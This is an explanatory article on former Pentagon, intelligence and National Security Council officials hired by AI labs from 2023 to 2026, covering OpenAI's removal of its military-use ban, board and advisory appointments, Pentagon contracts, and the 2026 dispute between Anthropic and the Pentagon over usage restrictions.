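# Pentagon and intelligence veterans hired by AI labs, 2023–2026

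## From a ban on military use to the first hires, 2023–2024

Since early 2024, American AI labs have recruited former officials of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates defense, intelligence and foreign policy for the president. AI labs here are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI has hired more veterans of the Biden administration than any other AI company. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at 22 in August 2026, compared with 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. That count overstates defense hiring because it includes people from the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and it leaves out anyone who served only under other presidents.

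The definition of a defense or intelligence post is partly a matter of choice. Military commands clearly count, and so do the civilian offices that oversee them, such as that of the under secretary of defense for policy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, also clearly counts. The Commerce Department's CHIPS office is a harder case because it paid out subsidies for computer chip factories but had its own National Security Division. Some of the people whom critics list as national security insiders are also hard to classify, because they were aides to a hawkish senator and had little experience in the executive branch.

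The jobs at the companies also differ. A director sits on the board and votes on the largest decisions, including who runs the company, but does no daily management. A staff member has no such vote but may matter more to a particular contract, because staff meet the customer and draft the terms. Their contact with government is limited by cooling-off periods, during which the law bars former officials from lobbying their old agencies on certain matters. An adviser gives opinions that the company can ignore. OpenAI (2024) included all three roles in the Safety and Security Committee it set up in May of that year. Four directors led the committee, five technical and policy experts from the staff joined them, and two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, advised from outside. Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, took a different kind of advisory post at OpenAI in November 2026. As a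 "senior counselor", he advises the leadership and helps OpenAI's own teams understand what national security institutions need.

### The usage policy

In 2023 the labs employed few Pentagon or intelligence veterans. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Texas congressman, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 but left before the company changed its stance on military work.

OpenAI's published usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), published by The Intercept, reports that this wording stood until January 10, 2024. It is less clear how strictly OpenAI enforced the ban. In 2023 the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it, and some of the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military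 personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

The new policy prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI removed the phrase "military and warfare" without announcing the deletion. In the changelog attached to its *Usage policies* (2026), the company still describes the January 2024 revision only as clearer and more specific to each service.

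OpenAI first explained the change as a matter of drafting. Its spokesman Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could remember and apply. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, spoke more bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16. Futurism quoted her as saying that the old rule had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out work OpenAI considered worthwhile. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported her examples, which were security software for open-source code and early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

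The wish for national security work fits the dates better than the other explanation. DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest OpenAI was helping with, in 2023, while the ban was in force. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was "already working with DARPA" and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this. The rewrite therefore brought the rules into line with work the company was already doing.

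OpenAI's policy still prohibited many uses. Felix said that no customer, including the military, could use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. Semafor reported that Makanju said in Davos that the weapons ban would remain. The policy also barred communications surveillance and unauthorized monitoring of individuals. But Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, and the critics The Intercept consulted focused on that gap. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought that OpenAI had moved from a test of safety to a test of legality, and much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the narrower word "weapons" to leave room for command systems and other equipment used with weapons. She called it disingenuous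 to supply a warfighting platform while disclaiming the weapons that are part of it.

OpenAI has since made the arrangement more explicit. The version in force since November 20, 2026 still prohibits weapons development, procurement and use, requires the company's review and approval for intelligence and national security uses, and allows OpenAI to grant exceptions to particular partners. The blanket ban had needed little interpretation, but once it was gone, somebody at OpenAI had to decide which military uses were acceptable and write those decisions into agreements.

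### Katrina Mulligan

That work went to Katrina Mulligan, who joined in February 2024, a month after the policy change. *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), an investigation for the news outlet The Lever, gives the date.

Accounts of Mulligan's last government post differ. Burke describes her as a senior staff member advising the assistant secretary of defense for special operations. Her official biographies, Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* and Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, both give her last post as chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth. She held the special operations job before that, as principal deputy assistant secretary in the civilian office that oversees US Special Operations Command. Lawfare's *Katrina Mulligan* lists earlier jobs at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Counterterrorism Center, the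 NSC and the Justice Department's National Security Division. She also ran national security policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

At OpenAI she became the first head of national security policy and partnerships. In the UCLA Law interview *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), she said that on a given day she might design guardrails for using the technology, structure agreements with the Pentagon and other security customers, or negotiate terms. She said she had moved because she had become convinced that the decade's most important national security decisions would happen at AI companies and not in government.

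The job thus involves both bringing in military customers and setting limits on them. Someone who has worked in special operations policy may write better limits than an engineer would, but she also has a commercial reason to keep them loose. OpenAI has not explained how it resolves conflicts between the two duties. Burke stresses the commercial side and quotes Seth Harp, a journalist who covers special operations, who predicted that her connections could help OpenAI win money from the classified "black budget", but Burke does not name any such contract.

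### Paul Nakasone and the Safety and Security Committee

The appointment that drew the most criticism that year was to OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2024) announced on June 13, 2024 that Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star Army general, had become a director. He had helped create US Cyber Command, the military command for operations on computer networks, and had led both it and the NSA from 2018 until early 2024. A photograph in Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) shows him testifying to a House committee as head of Cyber Command on January 31, less than five months before OpenAI's announcement. After leaving the Army, he also became founding director of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Defense, a research professor and a special adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of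 Directors* (2024).

OpenAI put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which was then two weeks old and could only make recommendations. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards, after which the full board would review its advice. One of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was meant to examine. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee of the board, led by the AI researcher Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). By February 2025 it oversaw major model releases and had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved" (OpenAI, 2025).

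OpenAI completed a restructuring on October 28, 2025, which its chair described that day in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit parent was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board and governs safety and security practices in the for-profit as well. According to Inside Philanthropy's profile of the directors, Nakasone sits on both the board and the committee, and the committee can require fixes to a model before its release.

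The two boards are easy to confuse. When the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The OpenAI Foundation specified that he would be a non-voting observer on the for-profit's board.

OpenAI's descriptions of the committee cover model releases and security practice but not the choice of customers. On paper, then, Nakasone's seat there gives him more say over whether a model is released than over who buys it, though his vote on the full board covers a wider range of decisions.

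### The objections to Nakasone, and OpenAI's answer

Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, quoted him. Its reporter Stavroula Pabst wrote more cautiously that although OpenAI's rules forbade communications surveillance, appointing a former NSA director suggested that such rules might not hold.

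The evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of the NSA's history, and Snowden's disclosures came five years before Nakasone took over the agency. Pabst gave no instance of OpenAI passing users' data to the NSA. The worry about the rules themselves has aged better. OpenAI now permits intelligence uses that it has approved, and although its principles prohibit the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance, outsiders have to trust the company to apply them. After OpenAI reached a new agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, former military officials told The Intercept (2026) that they had grave concerns about what the public knew of it. One of them, the former Army under secretary Brad Carson, had no confidence in its language. (Carson has an interest of his own: he co-founded a political group that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, partly funds.)

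Responsible Statecraft also objected to the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that those posts regulate or buy from. Pabst argued that it leads to conflicts of interest and large military contracts, and cited research that put the combined ceilings of major tech firms' military and intelligence contracts from 2019 to 2022 at $53 billion or more. A ceiling is the most the government may spend on a contract, which can be far more than it actually pays. In June 2024 OpenAI had little defense business that could create such a conflict.

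OpenAI now has more military business, including with Nakasone's former command. The researcher Jack Poulson found a contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command that had paid out about $3.5 million, roughly 75% more than the $2 million committed under the company's first large Pentagon agreement. This is the most concrete support for the objection. It shows a relationship between Nakasone's former command and his present company, but not that he had any part in it. Lovelace (2025), in The Washington Times, called him a facilitator of collaboration between spies and AI makers, which would matter if it referred to particular deals. Burke, who is critical of these hires, credits the 2026 Pentagon agreement to a staff member, Joseph Larson, rather than to Nakasone.

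OpenAI defended Nakasone's appointment on security grounds, saying he would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", as Fortune reported. It said it needed to protect its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival state that copied the weights could run the model without having paid to train it. Few people have spent as long as Nakasone defending against foreign government hackers, and OpenAI's other choices fit its explanation. Rob Joyce, whom Carrier Management (2024) identifies as a former NSA cybersecurity director, was advising the company on security before Nakasone arrived. In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, the security chief of the data contractor Palantir, as its own security chief.

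Those choices also weaken the argument a little. If OpenAI could get NSA expertise from Joyce as an adviser, the need for expertise does not by itself explain a board seat. A director also brings standing with governments and others, which OpenAI's announcement did not discuss.

### Sasha Baker and the other hires of 2024

Sasha Baker had held the highest civilian policy post of anyone OpenAI hired that year. She was acting under secretary of defense for policy in 2023, after the Senate confirmed her as deputy in February 2022. Before that, according to Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*, she was the NSC's senior director for strategic planning, national security adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren and deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter.

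Burke says she joined OpenAI in August 2024, but no second source confirms the month. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, lists her as a visiting fellow for the academic year that began around then, though she could have held both positions. Her title is better documented. *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026), published by Nextgov in April, gives it as head of national security policy, as does the September program for OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an event on cyber defense. The title overlaps with Mulligan's, but the Revolving Door Project lists Mulligan as responsible for government partnerships and Baker for policy. Much of Baker's visible work is public argument. In the April remarks, she said that defense organizations would have to transform their workforces if humans were to keep making the final decisions.

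Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz also joined OpenAI in August 2024, from the CHIPS office. Dwyer had directed the office's work to build its $39 billion investment portfolio, and Schwartz had led its National Security Division. Both had earlier worked at the Pentagon, Dwyer as the top aide to its head of research and Schwartz as an adviser on terrorism and South Asia. Burke reports that OpenAI wanted them to work on data centers and infrastructure, so their hiring is weak evidence of a push for military sales.

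This affects how to read The Lever's headline finding that OpenAI hired "over a dozen" government insiders with national security experience. Burke describes 14 people who joined between 2024 and early 2026, several by job rather than name. Two, Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, came from Senator Lindsey Graham's office and are registered lobbyists. Another, Laphonza Butler, is a former senator who became an adviser. One more worked on national security at the Justice Department. The remaining ten, including Dwyer and Schwartz, had worked at the Pentagon, the NSA or the NSC. The list omits Joyce, who would qualify on any definition.

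The pattern holds even with the smaller number. Burke suggests that the motive was to cover heavy losses with Pentagon money, but he infers this from the order of events and presents it as an inference. The hires did not bring about the policy change, since they all came after it.

### The Anduril partnership

By the autumn OpenAI was looking for military customers. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, described its partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies, which OpenAI hoped would lead to Pentagon work. Some of its technology had already reached defense and intelligence agencies through Microsoft, which had agreed with Palantir in August to offer them AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 model on classified networks. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, so OpenAI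 did not need Pentagon veterans of its own for this channel.

In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a defense technology company, to improve the systems that protect American and allied forces from drones. Burke wrongly dates the deal to June 2025, but Lovelace cites Anduril's own statement from December 2024. The correct date matters because it puts the partnership before OpenAI's first large Pentagon contract and within a year of the ban's removal. Mulligan's job included structuring agreements of this kind, though there is no published account of who negotiated this one.

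OpenAI could present the work as defensive because its purpose was to protect soldiers from attack. But stopping a drone often means destroying it, and in January Felix had listed destroying property among the uses forbidden to any military customer. When the wording changed, Suchman had raised the question of whether software that helps detect or track a target counts as part of the weapon that hits it. Soon afterwards, Anduril and Palantir were assembling a consortium to bid jointly for military contracts, with OpenAI and SpaceX among the prospective members, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Responsible Statecraft.

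## Government divisions and an advisory council, 2025

By mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both organized their scattered government work into something closer to departments. On June 2, Mulligan said at the AI+ Expo, a Washington conference that attracts military and intelligence officials, that she was working on four projects involving the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base. The Washington Times reported that she gave few details about the Pentagon and intelligence projects. Two weeks later, OpenAI brought its government work together under one name.

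### OpenAI for Government

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government on June 16 to bring its best models to public servants at every level of government. The new division took over ChatGPT Gov, a version of the chatbot for agencies, and existing work with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. It also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis". OpenAI called it an "initiative", which Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted is less than a formal business unit.

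Joseph Larson, who leads OpenAI's government division as vice president and head of government, arrived only in July, according to Wash100's *Joseph Larson*. CSIS's *Joseph Larson*, a think tank biography, lists jobs at the defense contractors Palantir and Anduril, then one running Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applied machine learning to drone video and other imagery. From June 2022 he was the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer for algorithmic warfare. He then returned to Anduril, OpenAI's partner in the drone-defense work, before joining OpenAI.

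Mulligan ran the national security side, according to Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (June 2025). Felipe Millon leads government sales. MeriTalk calls him OpenAI's "first government hire", a reference to his customers rather than his background. The Org's *Felipe Millon* lists jobs at Amazon Web Services and Lockheed Martin but no government post. Alexis Bonnell, the head of AI adoption and deployment, came from government. Her former jobs include chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the customers the division had inherited, according to MeriTalk's *Alexis Bonnell*.

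OpenAI has a separate National Security Policy team. The job notice *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* places it inside Global Affairs, the department that deals with policymakers. Separating policy from sales could ease the conflict between the two duties in Mulligan's original job. The separation may be limited, since OpenAI also announced the launch of its government division under the Global Affairs label.

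The division has grown mainly by offering ordinary office staff cheap access to ChatGPT. More than one million government employees could use it under the division's agreements by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Most of the successes OpenAI listed then were civilian, such as digitizing tax forms faster in Georgia.

### The $200 million contract

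The first contract under the new name came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI projects across the armed services. Larson, who had worked at the CDAO, joined OpenAI after the award, so his hiring cannot explain the contract, though his knowledge of the office may have been a reason to hire him.

The two parties described the work differently. The Pentagon said the prototypes would address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI mentioned administrative operations, health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense", but not warfighting. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the project would include prototype agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An OpenAI official added that the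 company's usage policy still prohibited weapons work. The accounts are compatible, because much military work involves no weapons, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement would have expected a project about administration and network security.

The $200 million that press reports often gave as the contract's value was its ceiling. At the time of the award, the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, which is 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page in a database of federal contracts, shows obligations still at $2.0 million on March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the contract's listed potential value by one dollar. This record suggests that the deal resembles the big technology contracts that spread a headline figure over many years and guarantee little of it, though Breaking Defense had expected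 it to differ from them.

OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command dates from October 2025 and covers "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows the full $3.5 million ceiling as obligated from the start.

Both deals are "other transaction" agreements, a form of purchase outside the standard federal contracting rules. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, these agreements are appealing because almost everything in them is negotiable and the Pentagon can move a successful prototype into production without another competition. A $2 million prototype can therefore be worth far more than that to a company. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, told the Bulletin that they were also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. USASpending, the usual public database,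 leaves them out, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. Poulson says this is partly why the Cyber Command contract went unnoticed. The Government Accountability Office found in September 2025 that the Pentagon itself did not keep good track of its data on them, so the $2.0 million figure deserves some caution too.

### Chhabra, Meyer and Claude Gov

Anthropic's best-known recruit, Tarun Chhabra, came from the White House, where he was the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security from 2021 to 2025. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls and on inbound and outbound investment. He was previously a speechwriter to the secretary of defense and the NSC's director of strategic planning, according to *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises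 Congress. He became Anthropic's head of national security policy and still held that post in February 2026. He has continued to argue for export controls, which also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Joel Meyer is Anthropic's head of federal civilian business. CSET's *Joel Meyer* says he was an NSC director and then a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up the department's first AI task force. CSET is the Georgetown research center where Chhabra was once a senior fellow. Because Meyer's customers are civilian agencies, his job is better evidence of a push into government generally than into defense. The White House later complained about the number of Biden-era officials on Anthropic's staff.

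Anthropic, like OpenAI, had some government business before its most senior former officials joined, and its intelligence work began before Chhabra left the NSC. Poulson reports that the company had worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, and that it hired Steve Sloss, a former Palantir employee, to pitch to US intelligence agencies.

In 2025 Anthropic also offered these customers their own models. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions of its model Claude for classified settings that better understand defense documents, languages important to national security and cybersecurity data. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which makes them more useful to analysts whose job is to read secret documents. Anthropic's usage policy still governs what customers may do with the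 models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reported in August that Claude Gov was running at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and that agencies could get it for a symbolic $1.

### Richard Fontaine and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Richard Fontaine is not on Anthropic's staff, but he has more formal power there than Chhabra or Meyer. Anthropic announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises its leadership on the benefits and risks of AI. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has worked at the NSC, in the State Department and in Congress, where he advised Senator John McCain, and he spent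 four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

Anthropic's stock market prospectus gives the trust the right to appoint a majority of the board, and Fontaine was one of four sitting trustees in November 2026, according to Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026). Fontaine therefore helps choose most of Anthropic's directors but does not vote on the board's decisions, whereas Nakasone has one vote on OpenAI's board.

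Jacobin, a socialist magazine, treats his seat as a sign that Anthropic and the national security establishment are merging. The article bases this on his affiliations, particularly his think tank and the Trilateral Commission, a private association of officials, executives and academics whose North American group he directs. It does not connect him to any choice of director or any contract. The article is right that the seat matters, because few outsiders have comparable power over an AI lab, and the trust said it picked him for his national security experience.

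### The advisory council

On August 27, 2025, Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose eleven founding members included Fontaine (Anthropic, 2025). Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reproduces their biographies.

| Member | Chief former posts | Other positions in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Republican senator from Missouri; member of the Intelligence Committee | Board of Nightwing, a cyber company |
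| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator McCain; NSC and State Department posts | Head of the Center for a New American Security; Anthropic trustee |
| Christopher Fonzone | General counsel to the Director of National Intelligence; head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | None listed |
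| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump | Chief executive of Wolverine Global |
| Josh Hodges | NSC senior director for the Western Hemisphere under Trump; adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Senior director at VEON; member of the US-China commission |
| Jill M. Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Biden; director of Sandia National Laboratories | None listed |
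| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer | Hoover Institution fellow; member of the US-China commission |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA; executive director of US Cyber Command | None listed |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting defense secretary and deputy defense secretary under Trump | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems; board of Leidos, a defense contractor |
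| Jon Tester | Democratic senator from Montana; chairman of the subcommittee on defense spending | University of Chicago fellow; MSNBC analyst |

Eight of the eleven members had held security posts in the executive branch, if the two nuclear officials count, since their agency maintains the country's nuclear warheads but belongs to the Energy Department. Blunt, Tester and Kuiken came from Congress. Five members had made their careers on the Republican side and five on the Democratic side, while Luber was a career civil servant. The Republican members gave Anthropic contacts in their party that Chhabra and Meyer, as Biden officials, were less likely to have.

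Anthropic asked the council's members to help find and develop uses of AI in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, deepen the company's partnerships with government, and support industry standards for responsible national security work. The announcement gave them no vote, no veto over contracts and no say over the usage policy. It did not mention pay. That omission matters most for Fontaine, because his independence as a trustee depends partly on having no financial stake in the company.

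Tom's Hardware read the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in the national security market and protect its supply of computer chips. The first aim fits the council's stated tasks, but the second is a guess based on the members' former jobs, since Anthropic said nothing about hardware. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council at the time, according to a Reuters report in New India Abroad, *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*.

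Hodges and Kuiken raise a more specific question because both held public posts when they joined. Six months later, the US-China commission on which they sat published Chhabra's biography, noting that he had not previously testified before it, which suggests that he was about to. If he did, a witness from Anthropic would have appeared before a body whose members had included two of the company's advisers.

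Anthropic promised to name more members in the coming months. Published accounts of the council don't mention anyone joining or leaving since, or any advice it has given. Its influence on the company is therefore unknown, and its clearest use so far has been to associate Anthropic with people whom officials in both parties would recognize.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic, Google and xAI prototype awards like OpenAI's, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A CDAO official had told Breaking Defense in June that partnerships with other leading labs would follow within weeks.

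The public record of defense and intelligence veterans at Google, Meta and xAI is thin. Connie LaRossa is the clearest case at Google. She led work with Congress for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies before handling national security policy for the company, according to INSA's *Connie LaRossa*. She has since left to lead national security policy at OpenAI. Bonnell also worked at Google, as its "emerging technology evangelist". The Revolving Door Project's count of Biden veterans at Meta is not limited to defense. No well-documented case has emerged at xAI.

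Google and xAI received the same contract ceiling as OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer prominent former officials, which weakens the idea that a lab needed them to win such an award. The Pentagon gave awards to most of the leading American labs at once and seems to have wanted access to all of their models. Veterans may still have helped their companies get more out of the contracts afterwards.

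Technology executives also joined the military. In June 2025 the Army swore four of them into a new reserve unit, the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had already left OpenAI. Reservists serve part-time and can keep their civilian jobs, so an executive could advise the Army on technology while working for a company that sold technology.

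### Mulligan and Chhabra at Aspen

On July 17, 2025, at a conference in Colorado, Mulligan and Chhabra explained their reasons for working with the military (transcript in Aspen Security Forum, *Cracking the Code*, 2025). Chhabra's argument was about competition with China, which he divided into who builds the most advanced models, whose models the rest of the world uses, and how quickly each government adopts them. He said the United States could win the first two and still face "some sort of strategic surprise" if its own military was slow to adopt AI.

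Mulligan agreed. She said governments had helped develop nuclear technology, GPS and the internet, but private companies were building AI on their own, so officials needed a regular way to see new models before release. For the moment, this access depended on people like her and Chhabra telling their colleagues to talk to the national security agencies. She also admitted that the change of president had set them back, because the labs had to start the same conversations again with "a whole new cast of characters". Old connections evidently helped less under a new administration than critics of the revolving door tend to assume.

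Mulligan and Chhabra both praised the CDAO contracts for leaving the requirements open. Usually the Pentagon decides what it needs and then asks industry to supply it. Mulligan said that in this case the labs had "a better insight into what it should be doing than they do". Chhabra thought there was "really no other way to do it". They may be right about a technology that few officials had used, but the arrangement lets a seller help define what the buyer needs. Former officials are well suited to that work, which is a stronger reason for concern about the hiring than any suspicion that they win contracts through personal contacts.

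Chhabra and Mulligan differed over using agents on the battlefield. Chhabra said the labs and the Pentagon had not thought enough about how agents might be used in war. Later, in answer to an audience question, he added that they would have to deal with this much sooner than people expected. Mulligan, asked about battlefield use, said "I would advise that we not start there". She wanted to begin with military health care, including traumatic brain injury, and with back-office work such as helping the Pentagon pass an audit. She said that removing humans from critical decisions and enabling mass surveillance were things the labs "aren't in the business of doing right now", but she expected to revisit those limits as models improved.

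Mulligan's caution had limits. OpenAI had shown officials how its models could help develop drones and analyze satellite imagery, and she hoped the government would commission custom models to gain an advantage over rivals. When Emma Belcher, president of the arms control group Plowshares, raised studies in which AI had pushed war games toward nuclear use, Mulligan said she did not know them and answered that a war game OpenAI had hosted at Aspen had not ended that way. A single game is weak evidence against a pattern found in several studies. Neither she nor Chhabra discussed what a lab should do if the Pentagon insisted on a use that the lab's policy prohibited.

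## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, early 2026

Within months of the Aspen conference, the Pentagon was insisting on uses of Claude that Anthropic's policy prohibited. In the fall of 2025, the two sides were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic it would have to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

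Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. It argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Better models would strengthen this objection. It also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes could be grave, though better models might one day remove that objection.

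Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who decides how the military could use Anthropic's AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

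Anthropic already restricted the Pentagon less than ordinary customers, allowing it to use the model for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The restrictions were only contractual, and the district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated personally, exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4. The court's account of the decisive meeting with Hegseth names only Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, on Anthropic's side. It does not mention Chhabra, then head of national security policy, or the advisory council. Any advice they gave in private is unknown.

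### The ultimatum and the designation

At that meeting, on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers military systems, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

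Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban went well beyond the procurement law he first relied on, which covers suppliers to sensitive national security systems. According to Lawfare, no American company was known to have received such a designation before.

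Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. In court, Anthropic submitted press reports that connected this to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to a conversation with Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling.

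This episode is the most likely place to find a former official's influence, because questioning how a contractor uses a model requires some knowledge of the operation. But Michael did not name the executive who raised the matter. The district court also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

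### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI had also been talking to the Pentagon. On the afternoon of February 27, Sam Altman told a company meeting that a deal was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the technical and human controls between a model and its users, and would not force the company to override a model's refusal.

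Baker and Mulligan also spoke that day, when the government called Anthropic a security threat. One of them (Goldman's source did not say which) told employees that relations between Anthropic and the government had broken down because Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with blog posts that "the department got upset about". The speaker, a former Pentagon official, was attributing the dispute to public criticism. The account is secondhand, but it is consistent with what Lin found six months later.

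Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for OpenAI's leaders. The leaders worried that AI surveillance could threaten democracy, but seemed to accept the view that national security officers cannot do their jobs without spying abroad. The record does not show how much of the agreement Baker or Mulligan negotiated. Burke credits the agreement to Larson, the former Pentagon AI official who runs OpenAI's government division.

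OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract covers classified networks and permits use for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI listed three prohibited uses, which it called red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

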